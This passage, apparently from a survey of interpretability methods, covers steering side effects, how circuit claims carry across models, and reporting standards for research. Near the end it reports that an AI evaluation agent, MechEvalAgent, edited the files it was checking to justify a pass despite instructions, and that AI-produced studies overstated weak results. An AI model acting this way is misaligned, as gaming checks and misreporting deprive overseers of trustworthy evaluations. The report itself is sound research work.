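In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of steering's side effects. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts. They measured changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

Another model gave each free-text response separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, answering the instruction and being fluent. Yang and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any of them is low. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, whereas their ordinary average is 1.33. They used this combined score to choose one steering strength for each method, but reported the concept score and the side effects separately.

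Stronger steering generally had more side effects. Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting, in which a short instruction asks the model to express the concept. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. This ranking depends on how they combined the side effects, and covers only one family of models. They also found that methods that train the intervention tended to do better than those that average differences, so the weaknesses of contrastive activation addition may not apply equally to every form of steering.

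Steering can also have an effect unrelated to the vector's direction, because any large enough addition disturbs the model. Adding other vectors of the same length controls for this. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an effect of 0.824 for the intended function vector in a Llama model and at most 0.085 for the alternatives. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, but three vectors built for comparison scored 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175, so a random control alone would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task.

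### Vectors that transfer

Some steering effects carry over to new settings. When Yang and colleagues changed the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the vectors often still produced the concept, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) reports a more useful kind of transfer. Kirtane and Huang gave models worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. For each language, they made a vector from the average difference between parallel texts in that language and in English, then added it to the model's activations to bring the two languages closer together. The vectors raised average accuracy for every combination of three models and three datasets of mathematics and reasoning questions.

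Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its accuracy on a mathematics test in 12 languages by an average of 5.29 percentage points over three random seeds (95% confidence interval 3.04 to 7.77). Vectors built from one task also helped on others. When Kirtane and Huang built the vectors and chose all the settings using a different mathematics dataset, accuracy still rose from 63.5% to 65.9%, compared with 67.9% for vectors from the test's own dataset.

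The controls show how much of the gain depends on the language. In the main run, each language's own vector raised average accuracy by 4.86 points. The vector of the most similar language raised it by 2.58 points, and a random vector of the same length raised it by 1.42. The vector of the least similar language did slightly worse than the random vector. Much of the effect is therefore specific to the direction, but a random vector still produces nearly 30% of the gain.

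A steering vector that works in one setting may need a different strength in another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares steering in single chat replies with steering in agents, which use tools over several turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the strength. A researcher who tested only one strength could therefore conclude that the vector had almost stopped working or that it had become more powerful. Researchers who move a vector to a new setting should test several strengths in both settings and report the effect at each.

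### A record for one language vector

The table records Kirtane and Huang's German vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their scores imply that the mathematics test had 84 questions in each language, so the table also gives each result as a number of questions.

| Field | Entry for the German vector |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | More right answers to German mathematics questions after six worked examples in English |
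| Contrasting texts | Parallel English and German question-answer sequences, six pairs in each, with English reasoning in both |
| Construction | Average activation over all tokens in the German text minus the same average for the English text, averaged over the samples |
| Layer | Selected from layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30; layer 5 was the most common choice across languages on this test |
| Token positions | Selected from four options, including the worked examples only and the whole prompt |
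| Strength | Selected from 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Selection rule | Best accuracy on separate validation questions, with no steering if nothing beat the baseline |
| Test questions | 84, with no overlap in any language with those used to build the vector or choose the settings |
| Result | Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.0%, or from 56 right answers to 63 |
| Uncertainty | The published interval covers the average of 12 languages, not German alone |
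| Inputs made worse | The net gain of seven could include some questions that steering turned from right to wrong |
| Controls of equal length | French vector 76.2%, Bengali vector 69.0%, average of three random vectors 68.7% |
| Predictors | Directional agreement, *d*′ and the number of pairs, all computable from the activations used to build the vector |
| Side effects | The main results measure accuracy on the tasks, so a new user should test fluency and unrelated abilities |
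| Transfer | Vectors from other tasks and another mathematics dataset also helped on average |

The record supports the claim that this vector helped on these questions, but not that it works because it is specifically German, since the French vector produced one more right answer. Someone who wants to use it for German customer service would need to search for the steering strength again, then run new tests of accuracy and fluency.

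## Saying which models the claim covers

Researchers usually find a mechanism in one model, and readers often want to apply the finding to another. Steering settings that work in one model often fail in another, and claims about circuits can too. Researchers therefore need to record which models a claim covers and which parts of it should hold in each.

In Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a model is defined by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. A new model can differ from the tested one in any of these:

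| New model | What differs from the tested model |
|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | Nothing, so only the inputs or the method can change the result |
| Another seed | The random starting weights |
| Later checkpoint | The amount of training |
| Fine-tuned version | Further training, usually on different data |
| Larger size | The number or width of the layers, and so the starting weights |
| Another architecture | The design, and often the training data |

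The table isn't a strict ranking. A fine-tuned version of the tested model starts from that model's weights, so it may have more in common with it than a model trained from another seed does.

### What can match between two models

Two models can share a mechanism in some respects and not in others. Trott proposes five:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that do this job |
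| Development | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Position | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relation | The heads read from another kind of head in an earlier layer |
| Configuration | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space |

For two circuits to count as doing the same thing, only their functions must match. Position can mean an exact layer or a relative depth, but a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A claim about head 9 in layer 9 therefore cannot carry over as it stands to a model trained from another seed, though a claim about name mover heads might.

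Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters and were all trained on the same data. At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token in a set of English stories.

Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. This is a lenient test, since any two curves that rise from near zero to a plateau at about the same time will correlate strongly. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached slightly higher peaks.

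The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the positions had little in common beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the experiment doesn't establish that they have the same function in each model.

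### Three accounts of group multiplication

Two shuffles of five cards have the same combined effect as some single shuffle, and a small network can learn to identify it. The 120 possible shuffles form the permutation group *S*₅. Three teams studied how networks with one hidden layer solve this task, and each gave a different account.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix *ρ*(*a*) to every shuffle *a*, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network works as follows:

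1. It looks up the matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies *ρ*(*ab*) by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the two matrices then cancel out and leave the identity matrix.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for nearly all the variation in one network's input weights and 84.8% of the variation in its logits. When they removed the directions corresponding to the product in the more important representation, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in two architectures trained on seven groups.

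Fifty networks trained on *S*₅ from different seeds learned different sets of representations. This has been called weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of algorithms but not the specific features. Strong universality would require the same features in every network.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except when each matrix is a single number. They proposed that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that put card 5 in place 1.

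Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the combined shuffle belongs to that coset. The first shuffle puts card 5 in some place, and the second moves the card from some place into place 1. The combined shuffle is in the coset only if these are the same place. The neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle puts card 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
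| Where the second shuffle takes its card for place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is 0 only when the places match. If the first shuffle puts card 5 in place 2 and the second takes its card from place 4, the sum is −4. The network sets negative sums to zero, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect these mismatches. With 25 such tests, one for each combination of card and place, the network can identify any shuffle.

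Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on *S*₅ and 100 on the corresponding group for six cards. In more than 99% of neurons, activations were more uniform within each coset than across all inputs, and usually almost constant within each coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 *S*₅ networks. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For instance, a network that counts how many cosets two shuffles share would produce logits that correlate with the diagonal sums.

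### How the accounts fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed that both accounts describe real properties of the same neurons. In the most commonly learned large representation of *S*₅, each shuffle's matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors the way the shuffle rearranges five cards. Each input to a neuron depends on where one of these vectors ends up, so it comes from a single representation, as the first account says. The input can also take only five values, one for each possible destination, and the shuffles that send the vector to the same place form a coset.

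Neither earlier account fully explained how the neurons work together. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, so a set of five needs at least 25 neurons. This also explains why networks in the first study learned one of two representations much more often than the other, even though both use matrices of the same size. The less common one needs a set of at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

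Lan and colleagues blame the conflict between the first two accounts on incomparable methods, but both teams used the same task and architecture. Neither team had a test that could score both explanations. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, they got results in the same direction as before.

Their alternative was to turn each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A better explanation should allow a higher guarantee in less time. For 100 networks trained on *S*₅, the results were:

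- Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%.
- The combined explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with most networks close to either 100% or 0%.
- The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

The 0% is weak evidence against cosets because it depends on how Wu and colleagues turned an informal explanation into a program, and they accept that their version may have been too pessimistic. But the low guarantees for their own explanation led them to real gaps in it. In 45 of the 100 networks, some vector pairs were missing or the neurons did not combine as expected. These networks differed from the rest only in their random start, and all 100 had both properties that the earlier teams described.

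A more recent proof explains part of this pattern. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised network that squares its neurons' inputs and is trained on every pair. They proved that each neuron almost surely learns a single representation (and its complex conjugate, where that differs). For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, the neuron's random initialisation determines which one. The proof is therefore a reason to expect the same general form in every seed, but not the same representations. It does not cover the networks in the three studies, which set negative inputs to zero instead of squaring them.

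### Clock and pizza algorithms

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer does this addition. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the answer. On the dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which add up to 390°, the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

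In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock algorithm and found another, the pizza algorithm, in a transformer whose attention weights were fixed. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at an angle of 15°, and doubling that gives 30° again. This requires only an average and absolute values, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do.

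The algorithms also predict different logits for each possible answer *c*:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them using a single circle. It compensates by using several circles with different spacings.

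In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with attention settings between fixed and fully learned. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became more important, at a point that also depended on the model's width. Some networks may have mixed the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers and a tenth of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles at all, so a claim that "transformers use clocks or pizzas" would leave out most of the networks in the study that introduced both names.

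### Whether clocks and pizzas are the same

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for what the two have in common. They found that nearly every first-layer neuron receives the sum of two waves, one that depends on *a* and one that depends on *b*. Each neuron responds to a set of nearby numbers on a rearranged circle, and the network combines several such sets until only one answer fits them all. This resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

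This description held across transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, though later transformer layers also contained more complex waves. It is compatible with both the clock and pizza algorithms, which the paper treats as different ways to carry out the same general plan.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the supposed clock networks also use the pizza algorithm. They examined hundreds of trained networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both published networks, the first-layer activations formed the same flat disc, the shape that adding the two points on a circle would produce. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

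The arrangement still depended on the architecture. When the network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the activations formed a torus, the surface of a ring. Flattening this torus in a particular way gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two shapes as versions of one solution.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. The original distinction relied heavily on how the outputs respond to the inputs, while the later paper compares the shape of the activations inside the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, is among the papers that still treat clocks and pizzas as separate algorithms.

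In a record, the level of description matters as much as the list of models. The general plan covers more networks than the pizza formula but predicts less about each one. For example, it doesn't predict that a circle will work poorly for two numbers on opposite sides of it. A record should state the most specific description that held in every model tested, then list any further details that held only in some.

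### Circuits that survived training, scaling and fine-tuning

Claims about one language model can also hold for other models or checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Trott cites this work as evidence that circuits develop on similar schedules in models of different sizes. Tigges and colleagues also found that individual heads could change during training while the algorithm stayed the same. A claim about the algorithm may therefore hold at a later checkpoint even when the published list of heads is out of date.

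Prakash and colleagues found closer agreement after fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They studied entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The original model and its fine-tuned versions used mostly the same circuit, even down to its components, which makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the trained weights. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled information about position better. But this is one task, and fine-tuning meant to change a behaviour could affect its circuit more.

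Evidence from larger models is mixed. The three entity-binding mechanisms described earlier appeared in models of very different sizes, but in some model families, layers did not tend to correct each other.

### Wording for the record

A record should list the models tested, the models expected to match and the models still untested. For the combined account of group multiplication, the entries could read:

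| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tested | "100 networks with one hidden layer, trained on *S*₅ from different seeds. All had neurons that use one representation and are constant on cosets. The full explanation fitted 55." |
| Expected to match | "Other seeds with the same architecture and training. We expect both neuron properties in nearly all of them and the full explanation in about half. The representations will vary." |
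| Untested | "The full explanation in transformers, deeper networks and language models." |

The "tested" entry should give the exact checkpoint of each model, including any that did not match. The "expected" entry should give a reason, such as shared weights or a result from several seeds, and say which properties are expected to match. "We expect a head with this function in the middle layers" is easier to check than "we expect this to generalise". The "untested" entry should name the models that readers are most likely to assume the claim covers, such as larger or fine-tuned versions of the tested model.

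The number of seeds tested also limits how strong a claim about other seeds can be. An explanation that fits 55% of networks has a 17% chance (0.55³) of fitting all of the first three that a team trains. If all *n* independently trained networks match, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of matching seeds is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 47% for four seeds and 72% for nine.

Developers of large language models rarely release versions of a model trained from more than one random seed, so most records can't include this test. Those records can instead include the note "one seed; no others available", so that readers know the claim may depend on that seed.

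## Published reporting standards and the evidence that such standards work

In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed standards for what an interpretability paper should report. Much of what they ask for already appears in the lists in earlier sections. The standards differ more in who checks that authors have complied. Some rely on the author and the reader, others need someone to grade the evidence, and one has an AI agent re-run the code. None of the proposals includes a test of whether the standard improves papers, so the best evidence on that comes from medicine and animal research.

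### Disclosing identification assumptions

An identification assumption is something that must be true for an experimental result to establish the causal claim drawn from it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to list these assumptions, as economists do when they claim that one thing caused another. They set five requirements:

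1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only associations.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning that leads from the experiment to the cause.
3. Include a numbered section of assumptions in the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
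5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Their main complaint is that authors report a good score on a standard test as if it established the causal claim. They call this validation metric substitution and give an example for each of four methods:

| Method | Score usually reported | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The patch does not work through a dormant or parallel pathway |
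| Steering with a sparse autoencoder's features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Distributed alignment search | Match between the network and a simple algorithm | The search found a real match instead of creating one |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

Earlier sections described failures of the first three assumptions: the dormant pathway in subspace patching, the features that changed with dictionary size, and the trained direction that linked gender to verb number.

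Lin and Liu would have the IOI circuit paper list three assumptions: that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

### How far to trust the audit

Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit, in which one person first coded ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, stated the assumptions separately from the score.

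Two people then coded 30 papers independently and again found no section on assumptions. They often disagreed about whether a paper used a score in place of stated assumptions. Lin and Liu counted 19 of the 30 papers as doing so when they settled disagreements in the paper's favour, and 26 when they settled them against it.

The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The evidence that such sections are missing comes mainly from the ten papers whose main text someone searched.

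Agreement between the coders was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether a score replaced them. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. But a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement. When another person re-coded the 30 papers, agreement with the existing labels on disclosure was only 0.08.

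The paper also makes mistakes about the work it criticises. It describes Wang and colleagues as patching 10 attention heads, but their circuit has 26. It records no attempt by them to test their claim to failure, although their completeness test searched for the worst cases. It criticises them for not engaging with a problem that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

None of this undermines the argument that a causal claim needs stated assumptions. Lin and Liu also warn against treating their counts as estimates for the whole field. The earlier audit by Joshi and colleagues, which compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, had a larger sample but similar trouble with coding. Both audits suggest that a reporting rule should require items that two readers can easily agree are present.

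### Stating how a circuit was extracted

The reporting practice that Sheng and Fu recommend is narrower and mostly meets that test. For any study that extracts a circuit, they ask authors to state:

- which version of the circuit they report, such as a compact core or a wider graph that includes supporting connections
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold
- how they scored components and broke ties
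- the random baseline
- whether they treated the query and key parts of each attention head, which together determine where the head attends, as one component or two
- whether they compared circuits by heads, connections or something else
- any negative controls

Sheng and Fu's own results show why some of these items matter. Most of the overlap they first found between two models came from how they broke ties. They also took models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints and ranked them by circuit size. Treating query and key separately did not change the ranking, but raising the loss allowed after pruning from 0.04 to 0.08 did. A claim that one kind of training leads to smaller circuits therefore needs to state the loss threshold.

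Most of these items are settings the researcher already has, so reporting them takes a paragraph. But Méloux and colleagues want researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular search settings. This takes more work, because researchers can't know it without trying other settings.

### Grading the evidence

The website Mechanistic Validity, last updated in May 2026, sets out 27 criteria for judging a claim about a circuit. It groups them into five types of validity, four of them adapted from experimental design in the social sciences:

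| Type | Question | One of its criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the claimed mechanism a clear concept? | Some result could prove the claim wrong |
| Measurement | Can we trust the instrument? | The score is well above a random baseline |
| Internal | Do these parts cause the behaviour? | Removing them damages it |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | The effect survives changes to the prompts |
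| Interpretive | Does the description fit the evidence? | The authors ruled out other explanations |

The result is a verdict with five possible tiers. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines them roughly as follows:

1. Proposed: the claim is precise enough to test, but nobody has shown that the parts affect the behaviour.
2. Causally suggestive: removing the parts changes the behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size.
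3. Mechanistically supported: the parts are also sufficient, the effect is specific to the behaviour, and the result repeats.
4. Triangulated: methods with different assumptions lead to the same mechanism.
5. Validated: the account is complete within a stated scope, and it made a new prediction that later proved right.

The weakest type of evidence limits the tier, so good causal experiments cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. A verdict also has to state the claim's scope, its strongest and weakest evidence, and what the claim would need to reach the next tier. These entries would be useful in a validity record even without the tiers.

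The tiers are harder to use because the site's pages contradict each other, and two people who follow them carefully could grade the same claim differently. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published paper has reached the top tier. *Verdicts* reverses the order and gives Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of the top tier. In that account, trained networks use the clock algorithm, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that they use it at all. The definition of necessity also varies. *Verdicts* accepts one well-controlled experiment, while *Criteria* requires at least two methods.

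Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, published a tiered scheme called TRUST in November. It grades methods instead of individual claims, and each tier asks for stronger outside evidence:

1. The model predicts well, and the explanation is accurate and useful for a particular task.
2. Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which ones are controls.
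3. The explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks.
5. An explanation leads to a new experiment or intervention, and the results confirm it.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods on each tier as robust, partial or unaddressed. Iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions between variables, got the best grades, with robust on three tiers and partial on two. Contextual decomposition for transformers, the only one of the four that extracts circuits of attention heads, was partial on the first four tiers and unaddressed on the fifth.

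These grades need an independent check, because Yu helped to develop all four methods. Some of the evidence for the top tier also doesn't meet that tier's definition. In a fruit fly study, 16 of the 20 interactions that the random forests prioritised matched experiments already in the literature, which is not a test of new predictions. A heart disease study provides better evidence, because laboratory experiments later confirmed four of its five suggested interactions.

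Even a robust grade would not establish any particular claim. A good patching method can produce a misleading result on one model, so researchers would still have to record the conditions under which each claim holds.

Barez and colleagues also propose evaluating methods by their faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that measuring all five could require too many resources for large studies. Mahale fixes the tolerances for the filing criterion in advance, which avoids choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

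### Continuing review after publication

Lan and colleagues argue that one round of peer review is not enough, because people often find problems after publication. Their corrections end up in forum comments, social media threads and chat servers, where later readers may never find them. In one comment on the forum LessWrong, for example, a researcher re-tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing. This method swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

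Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for such results, including replications, negative findings and unfinished experiments. Users would debate guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates, much as Wikipedia editors revise an article. Software would track which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

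The paper illustrates an audit with an imaginary model that flags possible heart attacks from descriptions of patients. The auditors reproduce the study's main results, then notice that its only metric is the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to logit difference, several supposedly important parts of the model have almost no effect or a negative one. They reject the claim for clinical use until someone repeats the study with a better metric. The example shows that reproducing a study's results can fail to reveal an unsuitable metric. But logit difference can mislead too (see the section on metrics), so real auditors would want the separate logits for both labels.

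The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues published their proposal, but they built a simple automated checker. It prompts a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for items such as sufficiency, necessity and comparison with a null baseline. A toy explanation of an IOI circuit passed eight of ten items, failing those on repeating the search with other seeds and on exploring ties. Because the checker uses only the text, it can detect a missing test but not whether a reported one was done properly.

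### Re-running the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that runs a study's code as well as reading its report. The system uses an AI coding agent to check whether the claims match the evidence, whether the results are reproducible, and whether the findings hold for new models, data or methods.

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 research outputs. An AI research agent had produced 20 of them, half replicating published work and half exploring open questions. The other 10 were repositories written by people. Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one mismatch between claims and evidence.

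These figures are not failure rates for published papers, because two-thirds of the outputs came from an AI agent and an output counted as failing if it failed a single item. The system checked each output three times and recorded a failure if any check found one. Some items were minor, such as redundant code. On average, outputs failed 27.3% of the consistency checks and 60% of the checks on whether the code ran correctly.

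Some of the individual failures were serious:

- An AI-produced study of the IOI task concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference.
- Another AI-produced study reported a correlation of 0.66, but the re-run gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this.
- One repository written by people had no code for two of the experiments in the accompanying paper.
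- Another contained a notebook that would not open.

Three of the study's authors also checked the outputs, one person per output. They found 87 failures, and the system caught 67 of them. The system also reported 51 failures that the human checkers had not recorded. Some of these reflect different readings of the checklist, particularly about whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. One problem that the human checkers found and the system missed was a report that presented a score from a single translation task as if it covered the whole study.

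Overall, the system agreed with the human checkers more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could read the report but not the code, or read the code but not run it. This is a reason to be cautious about any checker that sees only a paper's text.

In early runs, the system sometimes edited the files it was supposed to evaluate in order to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and monitored it for changes.

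### Who does the checking

| Proposal | What authors provide | Who checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Assumptions, with a test or possible counter-evidence for each | Peer reviewers | Writing the section and testing assumptions |
| Sheng and Fu | Settings, baselines and controls | Readers and reviewers | Running the baselines and controls |
| Lan and colleagues | Claims, code and results that others can comment on | Volunteers and auditors, with help from software | Building the platform and keeping people active |
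| Mechanistic Validity | Evidence for up to 27 criteria | Whoever writes the verdict | Several kinds of experiment for the higher tiers |
| Sanchez and Yu | Evidence about a method's accuracy, stability and use | Experts in the field of application | Expert time and new experiments |
| Bai and colleagues | A report, runnable code, data and a guide to the code | An AI agent | Preparing the files and supervising the agent |

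The human checkers in Bai and colleagues' study took 2.2 hours per output on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. The agent usually took less than 30 minutes for an AI-produced output and about an hour for a human-written one. This makes routine re-runs more realistic, but only for studies whose code runs quickly. Repeating a large circuit search would still require the computing power to run it.

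The proposals that require the least extra work rely mostly on what authors write about their own studies. Researchers in other sciences have tried that approach for decades.

### Evidence from medicine and animal research

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised clinical trials, first published in 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of how completely authors reported their trials.

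Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on five. For example, trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) to describe properly how the researchers concealed the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients. They were 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size.

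None of the evaluations assigned journals or papers at random, so the endorsing journals may have been better in other ways. Endorsement could also mean anything from a recommendation to a compulsory form. Three leaders of the group that develops CONSORT co-wrote the review, but it concluded that reporting was inadequate and that journals needed to do more than endorse the checklist.

A randomised trial of ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal experiments, gave a less encouraging result. For *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019), Hair, Macleod and colleagues worked with the journal PLOS ONE, which randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts to its usual process or to a request for a completed checklist showing the page where the manuscript addressed each item. The journal told authors they had to return the checklist before review, but let manuscripts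 proceed if they ignored two requests. Trained assessors then scored the 672 accepted manuscripts without knowing which group each manuscript was in.

No manuscript in either group complied fully. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. Of the 38 items, only the description of the animals' living conditions clearly improved, with 74.1% of manuscripts in the checklist group describing them adequately, compared with 52.1% in the other group. The checklist also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

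Nearly all the authors in the checklist group returned the form, so refusal does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that nobody at the journal compared the forms with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which reporting improved when someone assessed compliance during peer review. They also cite a study of ten Nature journals, where reporting improved relative to other journals after the ten began requiring authors to complete a different checklist at the first revision.

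Reminding reviewers may not be enough either. In a 2023 trial reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, some reviewers of clinical trials received an email about ten CONSORT items. Authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items in that group and 66.6% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Editors surveyed in *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions* thought that trained checkers would work best, at a moderate cost, and that ordinary reviewers should not have to check reporting.

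The ARRIVE trial also shows how much the wording of an item matters. Assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species (kappa 0.90), but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test (kappa −0.03). Hair and colleagues recommend using shorter checklists and testing whether assessors agree on each item before adopting it.

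### What carries over to interpretability

Machine-learning conferences already use checklists. ACL published one alongside the paper by Lan and colleagues. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their five requirements to existing submission forms. If the result from PLOS ONE carries over, new questions on a form will change little unless someone checks the answers against the submitted paper.

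Much of the evidence in interpretability comes from a fixed model, which makes it easier to check than evidence from animal studies. Anyone with the code and weights can re-run an ablation and see whether the stated baseline gives the reported score. Re-running works well for checking settings and results, but less well for checking a statement about where a claim should hold, because that statement is partly a prediction.

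For this harder part, the psychologists Simons and colleagues suggested in 2017 that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality" that identifies the people, materials and procedures to which the authors expect their finding to apply, and explains why. The "expected to match" entry in the section on models does the same for a mechanism claim. Such a statement can't be verified on submission, but later researchers can use it to judge which failed replications count against the claim. For example, if a circuit is missing from the next three seeds, a claim that it appears in every seed is wrong, whereas the same result supports the decision to restrict a claim to one seed.

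### Objections and replies

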